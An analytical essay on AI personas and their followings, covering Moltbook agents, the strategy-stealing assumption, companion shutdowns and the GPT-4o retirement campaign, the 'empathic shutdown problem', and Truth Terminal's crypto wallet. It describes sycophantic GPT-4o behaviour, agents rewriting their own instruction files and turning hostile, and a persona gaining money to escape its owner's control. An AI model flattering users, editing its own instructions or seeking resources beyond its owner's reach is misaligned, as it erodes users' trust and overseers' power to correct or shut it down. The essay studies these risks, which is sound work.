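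The agents had a good deal of prompting. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that an owner writes two files: SOUL.md sets the agent's beliefs and personality, and HEARTBEAT.md helps govern when and how it posts. The platform supplied its own instruction file, SKILL.md, with suggestions such as "share something you helped your human with today". Many agents also shared an owner. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Anyone with an agent's key could also post in its name.

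Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate the agents' activity from their owners'. An agent left alone activates every few hours and posts at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person tells it to post at irregular times. For each account with at least five posts, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 indicated an agent running by itself, and one above 1 suggested that a person was prompting it. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

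These percentages are uncertain. Euronews (2026) reported Li's earlier estimates of 27% and 37%, which changed when he lengthened the period and left out comments. The content of the posts didn't confirm the timing measure, so he used a 44-hour shutdown as a test. His paper gives two conflicting accounts of how accounts came back afterwards. In one, everybody had to log in again by hand, and the accounts run by people returned first. In the other, the scheduled agents needed no attention and resumed before their owners did. The timing measure also doesn't show whose idea a post was, because an agent that posts every four hours may still be following a personality that its owner wrote.

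Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral themes. He stresses that none was clearly an agent running by itself, but he could classify only four of the six accounts by their timing. Just 15.3% of accounts were in the autonomous group, so four accounts picked at random would include none of them about half the time. His other evidence is better. Posts against humanity fell from 0.43% of the total before the shutdown to 0.06% after it, as we would expect if a few people had been behind them. The affectionate phrase "my human" came from the platform's own file.

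Other estimates also suggest that people had a large part in what became popular. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, judged 87.3% of a sample of posts to be AI-written and 6% human-written, but that 6% drew about 42% of the comments. Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* attributes two-thirds of the 1,000 most popular posts to people, but this estimate is weak support because it relied mainly on using a language model to assess writing style.

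Agents might still have learned to want an audience once they had one. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after their most upvoted post, especially if they were already popular. Their posts also moved further from the personas their owners had described. This resembles a person changing to please a crowd. However, the study measured the increase in posting by the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. If upvotes were easiest to get in the first days, most agents would have had their most upvoted post early and most of their posts after it, even if upvotes had no effect on how much they posted.

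*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites earlier work that points the other way, in which behaviour depended mainly on the SOUL.md file and hardly responded to social feedback. It also mentions that owners could lose control by letting the agent edit that file, as some do. In documented cases, the agent's personality then drifted or became hostile. If an agent gained followers by rewriting its own instructions, that would be the variation and selection that Douglas's theory requires.

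Some agents openly chased status. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists the accounts that connected the most other accounts, and their descriptions include "The King of Moltbook" and one that was "speedrunning" karma, the site's reputation score. The most central account belonged to a culture publication, and the third most central belonged to its AI editor. A publication has a reason to want readers, and the owner of the "speedrunning" account may have written its description as a joke.

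None of this is good evidence that agents seek audiences unprompted. The audience was also mostly other agents, and Feng and colleagues found that 65.6% of posts got no comments. At most, Moltbook shows what 10a Labs calls delegated agency, in which people write the instructions, the agents carry them out among thousands of others, and no single person controls the combined result.

### Could people field personas of their own?

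If a future AI did have aims of its own and set out to win followers, people might be able to respond by doing the same. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) defines a general version of this idea. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with ours) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for, as with money.

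The name comes from a proof that moving first is never a disadvantage in certain symmetrical games. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. They can't both win, so the second player can't have such a strategy. Christiano offers his version as an assumption to use in arguments, and is interested in the ways it can fail.

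The assumption is partly right for personas. Vedal, The Clueless and Elon Musk already run popular ones, and they can use the same kinds of model as any rogue character. Scale is harder to match. The spiral personas reached people because OpenAI had put GPT-4o in front of an enormous audience. Another large AI company could do the same, but a group of volunteers couldn't.

Affection is also less flexible than money. A spiral user may campaign for AI rights all summer, but would probably balk if the persona switched to fuel taxes. This limits both sides equally. But money can't readily buy affection, so a richer opponent can't simply outbid a rogue persona that has won people's trust.

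The match may fail if loyalty goes to whoever arrives first. Suppose one persona has the entire audience when an equally appealing rival appears, and each month 2% of fans choose again between the two at random. The rival will have about 11% of the audience after a year and will need almost three years to reach a quarter. If 40% choose again each month, the rival will reach a quarter in less than two months, so an early lead matters only if devotion lasts.

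Limited attention makes this worse, because a person has time for only a few close relationships, whether with people or AIs. It also makes success uneven. On Moltbook, a small minority of agents held most of the followers, and an agent's number of posts was only weakly correlated with its number of followers (0.25), according to *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026). If followings grow this way, people could copy a rival's strategy exactly and still get only a fraction of the rival's audience.

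A harder problem is that some messages appeal to people more than others. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's post, lists having values that are easy to argue for as an advantage. A persona that tells a lonely man he is the chosen witness of a new form of life has a more attractive message than one that tells him he is talking to a text predictor. A group that wants the public to understand AI could copy the flattery, but doing so would defeat its own purpose, a drawback the flattering persona doesn't face.

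Christiano has a related worry that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI that "seemed like a good idea at the time". The AI's values would then gain influence unopposed. Wei Dai, who argued with him in the comments, doubts that people can always copy a subtle strategy, because they may not understand it.

The spiral personas' strategy wasn't subtle, and flattery doesn't always win people over. The warmest chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial put people off. CivAI quotes a user who had believed for six months that a ChatGPT persona might be conscious. Then Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was blunter and challenged the persona's claims. When the user asked the persona whether any of it had been real, it answered, "We thought that's what you wanted." Lopez suspects that this answer was also flattery.

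## What followers do when a persona is changed or withdrawn

Withdrawing a persona is the clearest test of how devoted its followers are and whether the following belongs to the owner. People who came for the novelty should lose interest and move on. Devoted followers should grieve, protest and try to get the persona back, but their protests should fail if the following belongs to the owner. The spiral personas suggest that followers might instead keep a copy running where the owner can't reach it. Owners have changed or withdrawn several personas with large followings, most of them companions and chatbots.

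### Replika in 2023

In early February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role-play. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reports that Luka made no official announcement. One user, Butterworth, had been with a companion called Lily Rose for three years, and the two had declared themselves married in the app. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes how Lily Rose suddenly began to rebuff him.

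Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, gave safety as the reason, saying she didn't yet see how to make an unfiltered chatbot "really safe for everyone", as The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reports. Regulators' concerns also played a part, according to OECD's *Replika AI Chatbot's Removal of Sexual Features Causes Emotional Harm to Users* (2023). Users organised petitions and described their companions as "lobotomized". Their one-star reviews lowered the app's Google Play rating to 3.3 where PC Gamer's writer lived, and apparently to 2.6 in Sweden. Users also collected Replika's own advertisements for flirting and role-play as proof that the company had sold them the features it was now removing.

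*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used the update to study how people respond when a companion changes. Customers felt that their companion's identity had ended, and this feeling predicted mourning and a lower opinion of the "new" companion. The feeling may not have caused the mourning, since the people who were most attached beforehand may have been the most likely to experience both. The finding still explains why keeping the companion's name and face comforted customers so little.

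In late March Luka partly gave way, letting people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version. Newer customers could not. The followers had therefore got the owner to change its decision, although Luka conceded only what it took to satisfy people who already had a companion to lose.

### The end of Soulmate

Users of Soulmate, a smaller companion app, could not win a concession like that, because the whole service was closing. They got one week's notice in late September 2023, as Al-Sibai reported in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI “Soulmate” App Suddenly Shuts Down*. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the shutdown online and had ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American.

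Banks asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most experienced the loss as a death, whether metaphorical or literal. Many discussed with the companion what to do, and most coped by saving its persona to recreate on another platform. *What happens when your AI girlfriend dies?* (Dawson, 2023) tells the story of Felix, an IT specialist from Finland, who told his companion Samantha that "the new rulers of her world" were closing it and that he had to rescue her. Other users held digital funerals, according to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026).

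How users coped depended on what they thought the companion was. Some of Banks's participants regarded it as a person, others as an idea, a body of data, a part of the platform or just a function. Users who thought the companion could exist outside the app could try to rescue it, while those who thought it belonged to the app could only mourn. The study collected responses in the week of the loss, so it can't show who had moved on a year later. It also can't show how many users didn't care, because they had little reason to answer.

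### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and, without notice, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours. Many took their complaints to a Reddit question session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, where a student told him that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman backed down in five days and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). He said OpenAI would monitor their use of it before deciding how long to keep it.

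On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1% of users were by then choosing it each day, and that newer models offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Altman had promised ample notice, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026), and users got fifteen days. This time OpenAI kept to its decision, although business customers could use GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April.

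The campaign continued, and the table covers it through to October 2026. Most of the details come from *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The signature counts are the campaign's own, from its petition pages.

| Date | What supporters wanted or did | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Bring GPT-4o back | Thousands of protesters | Restored for paying users |
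| Late September 2025 | Stop passing emotional conversations to another model | A new petition | OpenAI defended the switching as a safety measure and continued it |
| January–February 2026 | Cancel the retirement | A petition with over 20,000 signatures | OpenAI retired the model on schedule |
| From 2 February 2026 | Release the model's weights for non-commercial research | 472 signatures by October | No release |
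| 28 February 2026 | Vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters | Just over 30 people, with hundreds of paper cranes | None |
| Late July 2026 | Release the weights, or at least promise never to delete them | A coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group | No response |
| 7 October 2026 | Release the weights as an archive, without training data or methods | One supporter's proposal | No response |

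The weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with GPT-4o's weights and enough computing power could run it without OpenAI. Releasing them would permanently end OpenAI's control of the model. The July coalition argued that this would be safe because OpenAI's 2024 assessment had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous action. Those ratings don't cover the harm that critics associate with the model, which is what long, emotional conversations with it may do to vulnerable users.

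The main petition began in April 2025, before the first removal, and had 23,930 signatures on 11 October 2026. It gained fewer than 4,000 in the eight months after the retirement. A few people kept organising for too long to call it a passing fad, but they recruited slowly and asked for less and less.

Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. The version from GPT-4o's launch day was due to end on 23 October 2026. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that the main remaining versions would stop on 14 January 2027. This gave developers three months' warning, although OpenAI promises in its list of retired models to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timetable.

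A similar protest began in November, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December. Some users threatened to cancel. The complaints in TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) are mostly about writing quality and cybersecurity work, but ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発* also mentions a user who felt they were losing a friend. OpenAI replied that it would generally retire models two generations old to free up computing power, a rule that means it doesn't have to defend each retirement separately. It had also given about a month's notice, compared with none in August 2025. Longer warnings and warmer successors may be the GPT-4o protesters' most lasting gains.

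### What the protesters wrote

Newspapers mostly presented the August protest as heartbreak. Lai (2026) checked this in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* by collecting every English post on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, excluding advertisements, duplicates and posts without words. This left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts, nearly four per account. Two researchers read all the posts and recorded the themes in each.

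About 27% of the posts under the hashtag expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. One writer had lost "Hugh", a "best AI friend and emotional support cryptid", without a chance to say goodbye. About 13% expressed practical dependence, including one from a creative professional who used the model as a business partner. About 6% expressed both, so roughly a third expressed at least one. The other two thirds expressed neither, and many of those were presumably slogans or short appeals.

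Lai then tested whether people who complained of losing a choice were more likely to demand rights. A computer searched each post for the language of rights, grief and lost choice. Of the posts that mentioned lost choice in any form, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others, a risk ratio of 1.85 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). For posts that described the loss explicitly, the ratio was 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97). The corresponding ratio for grief was 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96), which is compatible with no link.

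| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Used the language of rights | Used the language of grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As something "forced" or "imposed" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Lai concludes that the forced change turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights. The table supports this less than the risk ratios seem to. Posts that described the loss explicitly, but without words like "forced", contained demands for rights no more often than posts that barely mentioned it. Nearly the whole association therefore comes from the 31 posts that did use such words, and some of these may have the same author. Lai also counted words such as "choice" and "consent" as rights language, and someone who complains of being forced is likely to use one of them anyway.

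The posts are better evidence. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote, and called it a basic right. That sentence expresses both attachment and a customer's grievance, and OpenAI could satisfy both by offering the model again.

### Why the first protest worked and the second failed

Lai borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, when dissatisfied customers leave, and voice, when they stay and complain. Many GPT-4o fans believed that their companion existed only on OpenAI's servers, so leaving wouldn't have saved it and complaining was their only option. This explains why they protested but not why OpenAI gave in once and then refused. In Hirschman's account, complaints are most effective when the people making them might otherwise leave.

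In August 2025 OpenAI took GPT-4o away from most users on the same day. People who loved the model protested alongside people who used it for work and people who disliked surprises, so OpenAI could not know how many of the protesters loved it. OpenAI later said it had brought the model back after hearing from some Plus and Pro subscribers, who needed more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It was also an easy concession, since the model still existed and only paying customers got it back.

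Restoring GPT-4o also gave OpenAI six months to measure how many people would choose it, and by January the company had found that few did. Users again threatened to cancel, as Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reports, and some posted screenshots to prove they had. Fans in China, where people need a virtual private network to reach ChatGPT, wrote to the investors Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. There is no public count of cancellations, so the threats may have been mostly empty, or OpenAI may have accepted losing those customers.

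OpenAI's figure of 0.1% probably understates how many people liked the model, because free users couldn't select GPT-4o. According to the February petition, ChatGPT also kept moving subscribers to GPT-5 automatically, so they had to switch back by hand. If, say, one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option.

A tiny share of a huge user base can also be a lot of people. Clubic estimates 800,000 by multiplying OpenAI's 0.1% by 800 million users, but this is too high if the 0.1% refers only to users active on a given day. Even if the estimate is right, some of those people had chosen GPT-4o for work, and the main petition's signatures equal only 3% of that number. About 30 people came to the vigil, though most fans lived too far away to attend.

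Running an old model also takes computing power that OpenAI would rather use for newer ones, and safety had become a bigger problem since the first protest. Families began suing the company in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. In several cases against OpenAI, a user had discussed suicide with the model at length. These are allegations, and OpenAI did not cite the lawsuits or safety as a reason in its retirement notice. But it had been passing emotional conversations to another model since September, which suggests that it already thought GPT-4o handled them badly. By February, low usage, demand for computing power and legal risk were all reasons to retire the model, and there is no way to tell which was decisive.

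### China's rules on companions

Users had reason to plead with OpenAI, which could have changed its mind, but Chinese users had less hope of an answer when the pressure came from the state. On 10 April 2026, five government agencies issued rules for services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to keep up an emotional exchange with the public. This definition comes from Article 2, as translated into Japanese in the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers must make it easy for users to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. They must also file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, Latham & Watkins notes.

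The rules, which took effect on 15 July, also banned services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". That day, Alibaba's Qwen closed its companion feature and ByteDance's Doubao began closing its own, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*. Qwen's users lost their characters at once, while Doubao's had until 15 October to move theirs to Maoxiang, a sister app, before ByteDance deleted them. Doubao users had made more than 8 million characters by May 2024, when the app had 26 million monthly users. It had 382 million monthly users by June 2026, but there is no newer count of characters.

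ByteDance kept Maoxiang open, so the rules can't have banned companions altogether. ByteDance and Alibaba may have decided that a companion feature inside a general-purpose assistant wasn't worth the legal risk. A government's power goes beyond the four layers of control, because it can put pressure on the companies in all of them at once.

The users reacted much as Replika's and Soulmate's had. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate, had spent more than five hours a day talking to Scaramouche, a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*, and described the closure as a breakup. Another user, Chen, joined a rights-protection group, and on 1 August some users protested together on the social app Xiaohongshu. Sixth Tone reports no concession by the companies. Li understood their commercial and legal reasons and objected mainly to how abruptly they had acted. A company that can cite a regulation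 has an excuse that OpenAI lacked in August 2025.

### Can followers take the persona with them?

An owner's power to withdraw a persona would matter much less if followers could rebuild it elsewhere and be content with the result. Users can easily copy a companion's description, their old conversations and recordings of its voice, as many did when Soulmate closed, but they can't copy the weights of a closed model.

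Li made similar characters on other platforms and looked for traces of Scaramouche in each, but they always fell short. Chen had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a companion based on a former boyfriend. She moved its data to Maoxiang and paid for a replacement on another service, but neither felt the same. Tang, who used her characters to develop stories, gave up on Maoxiang because it showed adverts and the AI kept breaking character. These users spoke to a journalist writing about grief, so anyone who had settled happily into a new app was unlikely to be among them. Sara Megan Kay did accept the versions of Jack on her other tools, but she added those tools while she still had Replika.

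Fans of GPT-4o were harder to satisfy. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote in a post that Lai quotes, and she found few accounts of people moving to a rival service. After February, developers could still use the basic GPT-4o through the API, but critics complained that it lacked the conversational depth of GPT-4o-latest, the text version that many users preferred. The July coalition wanted the weights from March 2025. Neuro-sama's fans, however, have accepted one upgrade after another as signs that she was growing up. They could watch Vedal make the changes, whereas GPT-4o's users found the model already replaced.

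Not everyone held this view of GPT-4o. Clubic quoted a woman who wrote that her companion Marko had reminded her on their last evening that he came from her and was her reflection. Someone who believes that has a reason to try running the companion on a new model, as some of the spiral users did with their personas.

None of this shows whether a rebuilt companion is really different or only seems different to users who know it was rebuilt. Researchers could test this by having former users talk to both the original model and a careful reconstruction without knowing which was which. If users couldn't tell them apart, a persona would be easier to move to another model than its fans believe. A company could then ease their loss by explaining less about what it had changed, though that would be rather dishonest. But as long as followers reject the copies, the owner of the original keeps most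 of its power over them.

### Keeping retired models

An owner can also make withdrawal less final. 量子位 reports that in November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly or used widely internally, for as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, Anthropic staff interview it about its development and use and what it would want for later models, and record its answers. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it left the model available to paying users. The model had said in its interview that it wanted to keep writing down its thoughts, and a few weeks later the company gave it a blog.

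Anthropic's promise is close to the smallest thing that GPT-4o's supporters asked of OpenAI in July. It is easy to keep, because storing weights takes far less equipment than running a model for millions of people. It also leaves Anthropic in control, because users have no right to talk to a stored model and the company decides whether they ever will.

### The empathic shutdown problem

AI researchers use the term "shutdown problem" for the difficulty of building a capable system that won't resist being switched off. In the empathic shutdown problem, the resistance comes from people, whose concern for a system can make it harder for its owner to switch it off. This can happen even if the system doesn't want anything. If people enjoy its company enough to be hurt by its removal, they will complain, and the owner may decide that keeping it is easier.

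This happened with GPT-4o to a limited extent. The August protest kept the model in ChatGPT for six more months, while families were suing over harm it had allegedly done to their relatives. Its devotees were the people most exposed to any harm it did and the least likely to report it. Critics would still go too far if they treated the campaign itself as evidence that the model was dangerous. Some of the protesters simply wanted a tool that worked, and by the same reasoning loyalty to any product would count against it.

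Owners also have good reason to take users' concern seriously. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that companies should offer people ways to mourn, save memories and move their characters. Some people who lost GPT-4o credited it with pulling them out of depression, and an abrupt withdrawal could hurt them badly even if the model had been bad for others. If a system could suffer, that would be another reason to hesitate. Ignoring these concerns may do real harm, but an owner who always gives way to them can't withdraw anything people love.

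OpenAI first removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not in an emergency, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a popular model had to be withdrawn immediately. One hint comes from April 2025, when OpenAI took only days to withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o that went along with users' plainly dangerous decisions. But that version had existed too briefly to gain many defenders, and users still had GPT-4o itself. Removing a companion that people have talked to for two years would probably be much harder.

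Preserving a model's weights should help its owner act sooner on a suspicion, because the decision can be reversed, but it may make the loss harder for users. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a summary of *"Death" of a Chatbot* on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that people often believe the companion still exists and that the company has trapped or altered it. When the loss seems reversible, they can get stuck trying to restore the old personality from saved chats. GPT-4o's supporters know that OpenAI could bring the model back, because it has done so before.

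## Whether a following becomes money outside the owner's control

GPT-4o's supporters could not pay to keep the model running, because OpenAI held the weights and received their subscription money. A persona with its own money might be safer from shutdown, because it could rent servers and hire people even if its maker lost interest in it or wanted it gone. Fans spend a lot on AI personas, and strangers have given one of them tokens worth tens of millions of dollars on paper. Whether any of this money is outside the owner's control depends on who has the final say over spending it.

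### Neuro-sama's record night

During the Hype Train of 1 January 2025, Neuro-sama's fans bought 84,904 subscriptions and gave 1,201,225 Bits, which viewers buy from Twitch to tip streamers. Tubefilter estimated that Vedal might have earned over $200,000, including about $12,000 from Bits at one cent each. It didn't state the subscription price or revenue share it used, but assuming a $5 price and an even split with Twitch gives a similar result.

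| Source | Sum | Streamer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 84,904 × $5 × 0.5 | $212,260 |
| Bits | 1,201,225 × $0.01 | $12,012 |
| Total | | $224,272 |

Both assumptions could be wrong. Twitch charges less in some countries, and an average price of $3.50 would lower the total to about $161,000. If Vedal had a contract that let him keep 70%, he would have received about $309,000. Tubefilter's estimate requires only $2.21 per subscription after Twitch's cut, so it is plausible but imprecise.

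At $5 a subscription, buyers spent at least $436,000 in a few hours. The audience peaked at 16,000, so that is about $27 per viewer at the peak, although a few people buying gift subscriptions in bulk probably spent much of it.

The streamer's share went to Vedal's channel. Twitch deals with Vedal, not with Neuro-sama, so she can't receive, save or refuse money. Twitch could withhold a payment before it reached him, and after that the money was his. Few fans are likely to have misunderstood this, since most of the payers Ye and colleagues surveyed meant to support Vedal as well as Neuro-sama. The fans' devotion quickly produced a large sum of money, but the owner and the platform controlled all of it.

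### How Truth Terminal got its money

Truth Terminal is a harder case, because people addressed their gifts to the persona. Its maker, Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, ran a project called Infinite Backrooms in which two copies of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus talked to each other at length. Among other things, they produced a mock religion based on Goatse, an obscene picture that people on the early internet tricked each other into opening. Ayrey then gave an open model, Llama 70B, extra training on such conversations and let it post on X.

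Accounts differ on how independent Truth Terminal was. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) describes it as capable of posting without human intervention, and Ayrey said that it had written all its tweets. But in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with Agnew, he explained that he selects among branches of its output and steers towards the more novel ones. These statements are compatible if the model writes all the text and Ayrey chooses which of it is published.

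Selection gives him more influence than it may seem. Suppose one draft in twenty praises a particular token. Someone who reads twenty drafts has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), and could publish it without writing anything. There is no good evidence that Ayrey used this power to promote a token. He has said he is "not a crypto person at all" and seemed surprised by what happened, according to Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*

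The journalist Helm reports that the bot had only a few dozen followers at first. In the summer of 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed it and began joking with it, and in July he gave it $50,000 in bitcoin with no conditions. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* adds that when Andreessen asked where to send the money, the bot made up an address, and anything sent there would have been lost. Ayrey, its maker, had to create a real wallet and correct the post before the bot could receive the money. According to the same article, the wallet's first payment was $1,000 to Ayrey for access to an image generator.

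In October an anonymous person created Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, using Pump.fun, a site where anyone can issue a token on the Solana blockchain. GOAT is a memecoin, a joke token with no business behind it. Truth Terminal had mentioned the idea in a post and soon began endorsing the token. Supporters got a wallet address from the account and sent nearly two million GOAT to that address.

About a week after the endorsement, GOAT had a market value just under $300 million and the bot's wallet held more than $500,000. These figures are consistent, since two million tokens were 0.2% of the one billion supply, and 0.2% of $300 million is $600,000. The market value peaked at $1.3 billion in November, according to Fortune (2024).

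Most of the buyers were probably not devoted to Truth Terminal. People buy a memecoin hoping that someone else will soon pay more for it, and a funny bot with a famous patron was a good reason to expect that. The gifts were also a form of advertising, much like the free products brands send to influencers. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* (2024) compares the wallet to a billboard, because anyone who looked at its contents would see the names of the donated tokens. The wallet soon held more than 300 kinds of token, most of them worthless.

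One donation shows how people could act on the model's text without any instruction. Fans searched the old conversations between the two Claudes and found an outline for a token called SCOOP, with half the supply set aside for a character named Tim. Somebody created SCOOP and sent half the supply to Truth Terminal's wallet. That share was worth over $7 million early one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. Neither Ayrey nor, as far as anyone can tell, the model had asked for the donation, but the donors stood to gain if the bot mentioned their token.

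### Who could profit from the next post

If a post can move a token's price, anyone who knows what the account will post next can make money. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports that Ayrey held 1.25 million GOAT that other people had given him, and that he said he had not traded since the excitement began because he knew too much about how the bot worked. At GOAT's later peak of $1.35, those tokens would have had a quoted value of about $1.7 million.

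When Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, offered Truth Terminal its own wallet, the bot asked in reply what species "Russell" was. Traders took this as an endorsement of a token called RUSSELL. Protos' *Did ‘AI’ Truth Terminal just pump and dump a coin named $RUSSELL?* describes an account that bought a large amount of the token in the minutes before the post and sold after the price rose. This looks like inside knowledge, but it could have been luck, and Protos does not identify the buyer.

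At the end of October 2024, a hacker took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote another token. Traders trusted Ayrey as well as the bot, so for a short time the hacker could exploit Truth Terminal's following without controlling the model or the bot's account.

### Who holds the keys

Moving money out of a crypto wallet requires signing the transfer with a private key, which is a secret number. The network checks the signature but not who made it, so a program could hold a key as easily as a person could. Truth Terminal apparently doesn't hold one. In October 2024, Blockworks described signing transactions as something the bot might be able to do later, and MDZ says Ayrey gave it no access to its Solana wallet.

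Reports disagree about who could approve payments. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* says that withdrawals needed approval from both Ayrey and a "Truth Terminal council", but Ayrey said in 2024 that he managed the wallet. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reports that he announced a foundation in January 2025. Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate the dates and the two pots of money.

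| Period | Money | Who could approve a payment |
|---|---|---|
| From July 2024 | Andreessen's bitcoin | Ayrey and the council together |
| October 2024 | Donated tokens | Ayrey, until a trust or similar body took over |
| From January 2025 | Donated tokens | The foundation, with Ayrey and a finance committee involved in decisions |

Ayrey had some control over the tokens in the wallet, since he helped to arrange a sale of some of them in January. This contradicts All Global News's claim that he had no control over the revenue from memecoins created in the bot's honour, though the claim is true of the profits that strangers made by trading. It is also unclear what kind of body the council was. In January Ayrey described a lasting council structure as something still to be built, so the earlier council may have been an informal group.

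Ayrey said the foundation would hold Truth Terminal's intellectual property and wallet, protect it from outside interference and help it pursue its goals. He presented this as a short-term step toward making the bot an autonomous entity. The foundation also protects Ayrey himself. According to Vasileva (2025), in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, lawyers were looking for a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving him with an enormous tax bill based on their paper value.

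### Paper wealth and usable money

By January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds of token with a quoted value of $43 million. Websites calculate such figures by multiplying the number of tokens by the latest price, even if that price comes from a sale of a few hundred dollars' worth. The quoted value is therefore a poor guide to how much a large holder could raise by selling.

Small tokens often trade through a liquidity pool, a program that holds a stock of the token and a stock of some other currency. In the simplest design, the product of the two stocks stays constant. If the pool holds *x* tokens and *y* dollars, and somebody sells it *s* tokens for *d* dollars, then (*x* + *s*)(*y* − *d*) = *xy*. The seller therefore receives

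*d* = *ys* / (*x* + *s*).

Take a pool with 1 million tokens and $1 million, so that the price is $1, and ignore fees.

| Tokens sold | Quoted value | Money raised | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $90,909 | $0.83 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $500,000 | $0.25 |
| 9 million | $9 million | $900,000 | $0.01 |

The seller can never get more than the $1 million in the pool, however many tokens the wallet holds. In practice, new buyers might arrive as the price fell, or the seller could use other exchanges. But other holders might panic and sell first.

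More than $25 million of Truth Terminal's $43 million came from a single donation of 90,000 BORI tokens, valued at about $280 each. If a token hardly trades, its makers can add millions to a wallet's quoted value by sending the wallet a large share of the supply, which costs them almost nothing. Vasileva writes that Truth Terminal couldn't readily sell its donated tokens without essentially killing the projects behind them.

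Truth Terminal's managers did turn one holding into usable money. The wallet had received a large amount of Fartcoin in donations, another memecoin whose idea came from an AI chatbot. On 21 January 2025 the managers completed a private sale of 15 million Fartcoin to an anonymous buyer, who agreed not to resell in a way that would affect the market price. Amaral (2025) reports in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million* that the token still fell 13% in a day on the news.

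The $25 million in Amaral's headline looks like the market value of the tokens. Vasileva gives a price of $1.45 on 23 January, after a 13% fall. The price before the fall would have been about $1.67, and 15 million tokens at that price come to $25 million. The buyer may have paid less, because buyers who accept limits on reselling normally want a discount. Even at half of $1.67 a token, the sale would have raised more than $12 million. Ayrey said the foundation could now afford to hire a team, award grants and buy computing equipment.

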